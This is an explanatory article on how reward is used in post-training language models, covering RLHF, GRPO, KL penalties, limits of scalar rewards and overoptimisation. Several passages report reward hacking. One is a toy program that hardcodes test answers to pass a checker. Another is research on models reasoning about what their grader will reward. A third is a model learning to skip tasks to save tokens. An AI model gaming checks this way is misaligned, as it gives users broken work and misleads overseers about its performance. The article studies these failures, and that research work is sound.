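# Reward and its alternatives in the post-training of generative models

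## How generative models are trained after pretraining, and where reward comes in

Post-training covers every update that developers make to a generative model's parameters after pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. It turns a model that can continue a document into one that can follow instructions, write working code or carry out tasks with tools. The usual method samples outputs from the model, scores each one, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The score is called the reward, and the method is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning about choosing actions to earn a high score. According to Lambert's lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), the term "post-training" originated at OpenAI and became widely known with the release of GPT-4 in 2023.

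### Probabilities of tokens and of whole responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y1 | x) · π(y2 | x, y1) · π(y3 | x, y1, y2) · …

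So the model is also a probability distribution over complete responses, and post-training reshapes that distribution.

A toy example makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose a prompt asks for a short program, and a checker (a program called a "verifier" in the literature) marks each response right or wrong by running it on a few test inputs. Only four responses are possible. A and B both open with a loop (step u), but A then makes an off-by-one error, while B is correct. C and D both open with a lookup table (step v). C fills the table by a correct calculation. D fills it with the expected answers to the test inputs, so it passes the tests but fails on all other inputs.

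| Response | First step | Correct? | Passes the checker? | Probability before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | u | no | no | 0.60 |
| B | u | yes | yes | 0.25 |
| C | v | yes | yes | 0.10 |
| D | v | no | yes | 0.05 |

The reference model, written π0, is the model before an update, and the last column of the table lists its probabilities. Under π0, step u has probability 0.85 and B follows u with probability about 0.29. Multiplying the two gives the 0.25 in the table.

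Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change these numbers. Someone writes a good response, and training raises the log-probability of each of its tokens given the tokens before it. To see the effect on the other responses, suppose each of the four has its own adjustable score, or logit, and the model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A demonstration of C raises C's logit by 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and lowers A's by 0.60, B's by 0.25 and D's by 0.05. B's logit falls even though B is right, because the demonstration gives no information about any response except C.

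### The policy gradient

Reward training needs no demonstration, only a score r(y) for whatever the model happens to produce. The quantity to raise is the expected reward, Σ π(y) r(y), with the sum running over all responses. A checker is not a smooth function, so nobody can differentiate it. The way round this is an identity from calculus: the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y). Hence

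∇ Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = the average of r(y) ∇log π(y) over the model's own samples.

This is the policy gradient ("policy" is the RL word for the model in training). Developers estimate it from a batch of samples, and the reward enters only as a multiplier. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert explains that ∇log π is the direction in parameter space that makes an output more likely, and the multiplier is a measure of how good the output was. SFT uses the same gradient, ∇log π. With rewards of 0 and 1, the plain policy gradient is SFT on the model's own samples that passed.

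In practice, developers subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the average reward, and multiply by the result, called the advantage. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. In the toy case, the average reward is 0.40, since B, C and D pass. The expected gradient for each logit is π(y) times (r(y) − 0.40), which gives −0.24 for A, +0.15 for B, +0.06 for C and +0.03 for D. B rises, as it should, and D rises too. C rises more slowly than B, despite having the same score, because the model samples it less often.

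Samples are on-policy when they come from the model being trained. Each gradient step changes that model, so the samples quickly become outdated, but developers often want to take several steps on one batch. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early reinforcement learning work on language models, handles this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It also clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1, which discourages large changes to the model from a single batch. PPO differentiates a surrogate loss, which stands in for the expected reward.

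### Rewards fitted to human comparisons

No program can check whether a summary is good or a refusal tactful. People can judge such things, and they find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give either a number. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the two kinds of judgement. It assumes that every response has a hidden score and that

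P(people prefer y1 to y2) = exp r(y1) / (exp r(y1) + exp r(y2)) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)),

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. To fit a reward model, developers take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and minimise −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over a set of human comparisons. Only differences matter here. Adding the same constant to every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference, so the scores have no natural zero.

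OpenAI's InstructGPT turned this into the three-step method that later work treated as standard. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a pretrained model with up to 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors.

1. The contractors wrote demonstrations, and the team ran SFT on a set of about 13,000 prompts.
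2. For a set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine sampled responses at a time. The team split each ranking into pairs and fitted a reward model of 6 billion parameters to them.
3. The team ran PPO on 31,000 further prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and a penalty at each token discouraged departure from the SFT model.

The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

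Training still maximises a prediction of human judgement, and that judgement was noisy, since the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues fitted reward models to some contractors' preferences and tested them on the rest, the models picked the preferred response in 69.6% of cases. Such a score is a proxy reward, a substitute that is easier to obtain than the true reward, which would reflect what people want. The checker in the toy case is also a proxy, and it differs from the true reward on D. Training that exploits such a difference produces reward hacking, in which a model scores high on the proxy reward but poorly on the true one.

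### Rewards from a checker

In mathematics and programming, reward can be computed without human comparisons. A checker compares the final answer with a known one, or runs unit tests, and returns 1 or 0. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this setting as a drastically simplified kind of RL. Each action appends one token, nothing in the environment is random, and the response is scored once, when it is complete.

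The best-known algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward as a baseline. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of responses to the same question and takes the group's own average as the baseline:

advantage of response i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

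Every token of a response receives that response's advantage. The rest of the surrogate loss is the same as PPO's, including the ratio and clipping, plus a term that keeps the model close to the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question for about 144,000 questions and scored them with a learned reward model. The same formula also works with scores from a checker. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

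If twenty samples from the toy model matched its probabilities exactly, there would be twelve of A, five of B, two of C and one of D. The mean reward is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each A gets an advantage of −0.82, and each B, C and D gets +1.22. The tokens of step u get +1.22 in five responses and −0.82 in twelve, because the score doesn't show where in a response the mistake is.

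GRPO scores each sample against the model's other samples for the same question, so if all of them pass or all fail, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that such a question contributes no gradient apart from the term that ties the model to the reference. The paper's solution was to hold samples with nonzero advantages in a buffer and update the model only once the buffer was full. This avoids wasted updates, but the model still cannot learn from successes it never produces. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will produce a group of 64 with no success about 94% of the time. Clay and colleagues saw this problem when they rewarded models for reproducing one exact film quotation. A model that initially produced the line in about 3.5% of samples learned it after about 40 steps without progress, while a smaller model that started at about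 0.5% never learned it.

### The KL penalty and the distribution it leads to

InstructGPT and *DeepSeekMath* both penalise distance from the reference model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions p and q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ).

KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. A model that always answered B would have a KL divergence from π0 of log(1/0.25) ≈ 1.39. The divergence in the opposite direction would be infinite, since π0 gives some probability to A, C and D and the new model gives them none. When one distribution is the model in training and the other is its target, KL(model‖target) is called the reverse direction and KL(target‖model) the forward direction. The usual penalty, KL(π‖π0), puts the trained model first.

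With a weight β on the penalty, the objective of most reward training is

expected reward − β · KL(π‖π0).

The smaller β is, the more strongly the model is optimised for reward and the further it can move from where it began. The penalty is needed partly because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to that in its training comparisons. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a second reason, which would hold even for a perfect reward. Maximising expected reward alone puts all the probability on the top-scoring response, so if B scored 1.01 and C scored 1.00, C would get none. They call this distribution collapse and note that in practice it produces repetitive, less fluent text.

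The objective has an exact optimum, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Write both terms as one sum over responses:

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y)/π0(y) ) ] = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ).

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Let Z be its sum, Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β), and define

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

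Substituting π* turns the objective into −β · KL(π‖π*) + β log Z. The last term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. This optimum, called the tilted distribution, is the reference model with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). Korbak and colleagues interpret this reweighting as Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

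In the toy case, suppose the reward is 1 for passing and β = 1. The weights are 0.60 for A and e times the old probability for the others, Z is 1.687, and the optimum gives A, B, C and D probabilities of about 0.356, 0.403, 0.161 and 0.081. The objective there is 0.52, against 0.40 for leaving the model unchanged and −0.39 for always answering B. The chance of passing rises from 0.40 to 0.64, and the chance of a correct program from 0.35 to 0.56. B remains two and a half times as likely as C, because responses with equal rewards keep their old proportions. D's probability grows by the same factor as those of the two correct answers. At β = 0.1, A nearly disappears, and the other three approach 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The formula gives the distribution that training moves towards, but a real network does not reach it exactly, because all responses share the same parameters and each run samples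 only a tiny fraction of them.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π0(y) ) + β log Z.

In the toy case the log-ratio is 0.477 for B and −0.523 for A. The difference is exactly 1, the same as the difference in their rewards. The constant β log Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved that, for any β above zero and any reference model that gives every response some probability, every reward function is equivalent, up to a constant per prompt, to β times the log-ratio of some model to the reference. Conversely, if a tuned model gives every response some probability, then β times its log-ratio to the reference is a reward for which that model is optimal, whatever method produced it.

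### How much of post-training runs on reward

In 2022, RL was a small final step in training. In a December 2026 lecture, Lambert compares the computing time used for RL and for pretraining in three later models.

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | RL, GPU-hours | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | more than 1.7 times |
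| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

GPU-hours somewhat overstate RL's share of the arithmetic performed, because much of an RL run goes into sampling, which uses the chips less fully than pretraining does. Three models are also weak evidence of a trend. But estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Lambert reproduces, show a similar shift, with post-training and RL rising from 5% to 55% of the combined computing of OpenAI and Anthropic between early 2024 and late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

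*Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Reflection AI's model Beam went through more than 100 million sampled attempts at tasks in four weeks on 10,500 processors. Its reward penalized unnecessary tokens. Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a model trained with a naive version of this penalty "will just learn to not solve the task", since stopping early is the easier way to save tokens. His remedy was to do much more RL.

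Reward is now also used for tasks where no program can check the answer. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes heavy use of language models as graders for these tasks. It also reports that in a production run at Microsoft AI, the median software-engineering attempt lasted 93 minutes and 249 turns. Several 2026 recipes end with distillation, in which one model learns to match the probabilities of specialist teachers, but the teachers were trained with RL.

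The algebra of the tilted distribution gives some reason to doubt that reward is the natural basis for post-training, despite the amount of computing devoted to it. Korbak and colleagues concluded from this algebra that developers should first write down the distribution they want and then choose a way to approximate it. They treated reward as one of several ways to write that distribution down. Rafailov and colleagues used the inverse formula to fit a language model to human comparisons without a separate reward model, but the model they trained still contains a log-ratio that behaves exactly like a reward. These results leave open whether reward should remain the main signal for updating generative models, and whether methods that appear to do without it have removed it or only changed its form.

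## What a single score can and cannot express

In writing about post-training, "reward" can mean a statement of what people want, a weight on an update, or a goal that the trained model might pursue. A method that does without reward in one of these senses may still use it in another, so it helps to separate them before asking what a score can express.

### Three meanings of reward

When reward is used to state what people want, it is a kind of notation. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. Its meaning comes from how the rewards rank ways of behaving, so two sets of rewards that give the same ranking state the same goal. In the toy case of the four programs, doubling every score or adding 5 to each leaves the developer's order of preference unchanged.

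Reward can act as a weight on an update, the number that multiplies ∇log π. Developers often change this weight without changing the goal. Under GRPO, a passing sample gets an advantage of +1.22 when 40% of the samples pass and +4.36 when only 5% do, although the checker returns 1 in both cases. Other changes to the numbers do change the goal. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, also tries to beat the previous day's time. Unless the penalty for getting slower is as large as the reward for getting faster, the runner's best plan is to keep slowing down and improving again forever.

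The update rule doesn't determine whether a trained model pursues its reward. The policy gradient raises the probability of whatever the model did before a high score, and the score itself need never appear in the model's input. A model rewarded for working programs might end up aiming at working programs, at passing the checker, or at something that merely coincided with success during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Evolution is a looser analogy, since it selected humans for reproduction, yet few people organise their lives around having as many descendants as possible.

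Critics of this argument reply that wherever reward and task differ in training, a model that aims at reward will outscore one that aims at the task, so gradient descent should favour it. The usual answer is that training reinforces only what the model tries, and a model that never tampers with its checker is never rewarded for tampering. This answer is weak for easy tricks, since in the toy case one sample in twenty is already the lookup table that cheats. Pretraining data also contains a lot of text about graders and rewards, so a language model may produce thoughts about them early enough for training to reinforce them. The argument also applies mainly to policy-gradient methods such as PPO, since a system that plans by searching for high predicted reward pursues reward by design.

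*Measuring Reward-Seeking* uses the term "reward-seeker" for a model that targets its grader's judgements instead of the behaviour its designers intended. It reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. Training can reinforce such reasoning. This does not show that reward is these models' main goal, because a model may also think about the grader only to work out what an ambiguous task requires.

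de Font Reaulx has proposed a different division of roles. In the standard formulation, reward both teaches the learner and serves as its target. In de Font Reaulx's version, rewards are observations of a hidden quantity, which fixes the target, and other evidence can revise the estimate: someone wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less. This fits the proxy rewards of post-training rather well, since a reward model's score is at best evidence about the true reward.

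### The case for reward

The most general premise is the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton formulated in 2004. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. If it is true, anyone with a goal can in principle write down a reward for it.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues propose that maximising one reward in a rich enough environment will produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them and some social skill to stop others stealing them. Their main example from AI is AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose reward was 0 until the end of the game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences in Go, although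 nobody trained it specifically on openings.

Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the proposal is almost too vague to mean anything and that its defenders repeat it without specific evidence. AlphaZero is some evidence, but its score and its goal were the same, since its designers wanted it to win. Silver and colleagues also suggest that very different rewards may lead to similar abilities. If so, this is a reason to expect reward training to produce capable models, but it doesn't help designers choose a reward that would make the models use those abilities well. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley replied in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (2022) that a single number is not enough once the system also has to be aligned.

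In practice, reward relies on the more modest premise that people can often judge work they could not have produced. Silver and colleagues note that human feedback lets reward cover goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind, and Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, recommend policy optimisation for objectives that are "easy to evaluate but hard to supervise explicitly". Lambert, in *Why reward models are key for alignment* (Interconnects, early 2024), adds that a numerical score has gradations, whereas direct preference optimisation (DPO, from Rafailov and colleagues) treats one response in each pair as good and the other as bad. Such scores can be hard to interpret, however. In Lambert's own test, a publicly available reward model gave 2.38 to the fragment "I love to walk the dog, what do you" and 1.30 to the finished question.

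The practical premise is the best supported of these, and it can be true even if some goals can't be expressed as a number. But it supports using judgement, which people can also express through comparisons or written criticism.

### The conditions a goal must meet

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal has to be like for the hypothesis to hold. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between gambles. Each gamble assigns probabilities to histories, and a history is the full sequence of observations and actions. The preferences must meet five conditions:

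- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other. Indifference is allowed, but having no view is not.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which of them is better.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
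- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two gambles multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They hold exactly when the expected value of some utility function on histories reproduces the preferences. The fifth lets that utility be written as a discounted sum of rewards, each computed from one step. Bowling and colleagues proved that such a reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold.

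People can reasonably reject some of these conditions. Someone may not rank justice against mercy at all, which is different from finding them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means leaving out goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values.

Independence fails for a common kind of goal, a limit on an average. Suppose a developer wants the highest usefulness rating from a service that makes errors in at most 10% of its responses. Model F has a rating of 6 and an error rate of 10%. Model G has a rating of 8 and an error rate of 14%, so the developer prefers F. Suppose a third model, with a rating of 5 and an error rate of 2%, then handles half of all requests. Combined with F, it gives an average rating of 5.5 and an error rate of 6%. Combined with G, it gives 6.5 and 8%. Both combinations are within the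 limit, so the developer now prefers G. A fixed penalty per error cannot reproduce this reversal, because adding the third model halves the difference between the penalised scores of F and G but doesn't change which is higher.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) draws the same distinction in biology. A single reward can represent an animal's several drives, since a fixed formula can combine them, but it has trouble with a drive that sets a minimum requirement. Several rewards used together can express more. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies (rules that always choose the same action in the same state), some set of rewards can pick it out. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra expressiveness comes from violating at least one of their axioms.

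A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, and Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no such reward can express some tasks. In a version of their simplest case, a user wants a joke in either the opening or the closing of a reply, but not both. Let the opening score *a* with a joke and *b* without, and let the closing score *c* with a joke and *d* without. The two replies the user wants score *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, and the two unwanted ones score *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the wanted replies cannot both outscore the unwanted ones.

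Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some tasks that no Markov reward could express. The share of such tasks grew as the acceptable behaviours became more different from one another. They also gave an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

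This result is less of a problem for language models than it might seem, because a checker can read the complete reply and count the jokes. Bowling and colleagues show that any goal meeting the first four conditions can be expressed as a reward computed from the whole history, where the reward for each step is the change in utility it causes. Goals that violate the first four conditions, as in the next two cases, are harder for post-training.

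### A cycle of preferences

Suppose a prompt has three candidate responses, X, Y and Z, and the users fall into three equal groups. One group ranks the responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two-thirds of users then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. A score r that matched these majorities would need r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X), which is impossible.

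In the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of two-thirds corresponds to a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. Matching all three preferences in the cycle would require the gaps to add up to 3 × 0.69 ≈ 2.08, but the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even chance for every pair instead of two-thirds, however many comparisons there are.

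Uneven data make the problem worse. If the contractors never compare X with Z, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly by scoring X 0.69 above Y and Y 0.69 above Z. It then predicts that 80% of users prefer X to Z, but only 33% do. Training on this reward would favour X only because of which pairs someone chose to label.

Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, on the grounds that no coherent goal has cyclical preferences. That is defensible for one person, and each user in the example has consistent preferences. The cycle appears only when a developer combines their preferences by majority vote. A score that also depended on who is asking would remove the cycle, if the developer knew which group each user belonged to. Adding up how strongly each person feels would remove it too, but a choice between two responses doesn't show how strongly someone feels or put different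 people's feelings on a common scale. Nash methods instead give up on scores and look for a mixture of responses that no single response beats by a majority.

### Half heads, half tails

Now suppose a user asks for a coin flip and wants heads from half of all runs and tails from the other half. Let heads score h and tails score t, and let p be the model's probability of heads. The expected reward is

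p · h + (1 − p) · t = t + p (h − t).

This is a straight line in p. If h is greater than t, the best model always answers heads, and if t is greater, it always answers tails. If the two are equal, every value of p does equally well, so no choice of scores makes p = 0.5 the unique optimum.

The same holds for any number of outputs, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities. This linearity causes the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues described. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves the one-token version, in which a model that always picks the same token attains the maximum. The user's request violates what Bowling and colleagues call independence, under which someone who finds heads and tails equally good should be indifferent between either of them and a mixture, whereas this user strictly prefers the mixture.

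A KL penalty makes the objective curved in the output probabilities, so a mixture of answers can be the unique optimum. Suppose the reference model answers heads 90% of the time. If heads and tails score equally, the optimum stays at 90% heads. For an even split to be optimal, tails must score higher than heads by β log 9, which is 0.22 when β is 0.1. This difference corrects for the reference model's bias and doesn't reflect any merit in tails. The developer would have to recalculate it if β, the reference model or the wording of the prompt changed.

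A language model can identify a probability distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. Arabi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The same model could correctly name the distribution's family and parameters for five of the six types they tested. The best remedy they found without training was to tune the sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. This removed only 19% of the error, even when they used the right answer to choose the temperature for each target.

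### Scoring histories and batches

Scoring a history of flips instead of one output at a time, as a defender of reward might propose, would not solve the coin case. Such a reward could check the balance over many flips, but a model that can read its earlier flips would maximise it by alternating heads and tails, giving the right proportions and a completely predictable coin. Separate conversations also share no history. More generally, Bowling and colleagues note that rewards on histories can require complete memory of everything that has happened, and Abel and colleagues note that they are hard to learn because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with length. This hardly matters for a short reply, but it does for an agent that may work through hundreds of turns.

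Scoring a batch works better. If we draw two flips independently and give the pair a reward of 1 when they differ, the expected reward is 2p(1 − p), which is highest only at p = 0.5. The objective is still an expected reward, but it is no longer linear in the model's probabilities because each score depends on two samples.

One difficulty with scoring sets of outputs is that each set requires several samples. *Poly-EPO* (2026), which trains models on such scores, reuses one pool of outputs in many combinations instead of drawing fresh samples for every set. A pool of 64 outputs contains 2,016 pairs and 635,376 sets of four, so for larger sets the method scores a random selection. It then converts the set scores into an advantage for each output, since the policy gradient requires a weight for every sample.

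Arabi and colleagues show that, without that conversion, the obvious reward gives GRPO no training signal. It compares the proportions in a group of samples with the target and gives every sample the same score, so every advantage is zero once GRPO subtracts the group's mean. They tried splitting 256 samples into four groups of 64 and comparing the groups with one another, but training left the median error unchanged on most of the training targets.

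The batch score is also biased. For the coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, let the error of a batch be the gap between its share of heads and 0.005. A model that never produces heads has an error of exactly 0.005 in every batch. A model with the right probability produces no heads in about 73% of batches of 64, but a single head raises the share to 0.016, so its average error is about 0.007. The model that never produces heads therefore gets the better score on average.

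Their solution gives each sample its own number:

advantage of a sample = 2 × (target probability of its outcome − share of the other samples with that outcome).

If a coin that should be fair gives eight heads and two tails, each head gets a reward of −0.56 and each tail +0.78. Before GRPO subtracts the group mean, the update from these rewards follows, on average, the gradient that reduces the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the target. For the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, training lowered the model's probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%, still eight times too high. On five families of distributions not seen in training, it removed 36% of the error. Direct supervised training on the target probabilities removed 31% and did much more damage elsewhere, lowering the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 23 points.

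Arabi and colleagues call this number a reward, and GRPO uses it as one, but the score for heads is not fixed. It is negative while the model produces too many heads and positive once it produces too few. The number is a weight on an update, and the target distribution now specifies what the user wants. The developer must therefore be able to list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. Arabi and colleagues did this for coins, dice and survey answers, and leave free-form text to future work.

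## What happens when an imperfect reward is maximised

Even where a single score could express what people want, developers usually train on a proxy that scores some responses wrongly. In the toy case of the four programs, the checker gave D, the lookup table that fails on every new input, the same score as the two correct programs. Suppose we replace the checker with a judge, a language model that gives extra credit for tidy code, and it scores A, B, C and D as 0, 1, 1 and 2. Reward training with a KL penalty again moves the model towards the tilted distribution, with weights of exp(score/β).

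| β | Average judge score | Probability of D | Probability of a correct program | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.45 | 5% | 35% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 19% | 50% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 46% | 44% | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 1.88 | 88% | 11% | 2.39 |

The judge's average score rises all the way down the table. Correctness peaks at just over 50% when β is about 0.8, then falls far below its starting level. At first, most of the probability that D gains comes from A, and the correct programs also gain from A. Once A has little probability left, D gains from B and C, because its weight is the square of theirs.

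The checker does much less harm. It gives D the same score as B and C, so D never gains on them, and correctness rises towards 87.5%. The damage depends less on how often a proxy is wrong than on whether a wrong response gets the top score.

### The rise and fall in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels, and then optimised language models against the proxies.

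They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no parameters, but it changes the distribution of outputs, and its KL divergence from the original model is conventionally taken as log n − (n − 1)/n. With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, which they call overoptimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple formulas fit the gold score's gain:

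best-of-n: gain = d (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d (a − b · log d)

The coefficient a describes the early improvement and b the later damage, so best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several, which alone would be a weak basis for a law, but the best-of-n formula they chose using data up to n = 1,000 also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.

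Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise. Each extra proxy point brings only half a gold point on average, but the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that the fall requires another kind of error, such as one concentrated among the highest-scoring responses, like the judge's error on D.

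"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that adding a KL penalty to PPO, the usual safeguard, did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty's effect was much like stopping the run early. The paper warns that this result might be sensitive to the training settings used.

### How much more data helps

More comparisons gave better gold scores in those experiments, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the improvement. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a law in which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the reference model that the developer allows.

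The theory treats post-training as choosing one item from a large collection. Every possible response has a gold score, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, so when p is high, comparisons made for one prompt are also useful for others. The reference model chooses among the relevant responses without information about their scores. Two separate arguments give upper limits on how much a trained model can improve on that choice.

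The KL budget sets one limit. For any distributions P and Q and any function f, the average of f under P is at most KL(P‖Q) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under Q. Let Q be the reference model, let P be the trained model, and let f be t times a response's score above the mean, for some positive number t. Because scores are normal under the reference model, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

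gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, and the tightest choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt, and the trained model can do no better than pick the best of them. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so the limit grows very slowly with N. The exact bound is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), and it holds whether the labels are perfect or follow the noisy Bradley–Terry model.

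If the data are the tighter limit and p is 1, the simpler form σ√(2 log M) gives a maximum gain of about 4.3σ for 10,000 comparisons and about 5.3σ for 1,000,000. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by about 22% (21% with the exact bound). The largest useful KL rises from roughly 9 to roughly 14, and going beyond it risks overoptimisation without raising the maximum gain.

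Aouad and colleagues also prove that a real procedure can come close to these limits. It takes about √(2M) responses, ranks them by comparing every pair, and chooses the highest-ranked response that is relevant to the prompt. Since log √M is half of log M, the gain guaranteed for large datasets is lower than the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2.

The theory explains a plateau better than a decline. The proxy in the proof is each response's expected gold score given the comparisons, so raising the average proxy score always raises the average gold score by the same amount, but this is not guaranteed when the proxy is a fitted network.

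A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. Each proxy learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach using best-of-n or the tilted distribution. For the smallest proxy, √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M, so the returns from adding comparisons diminish.

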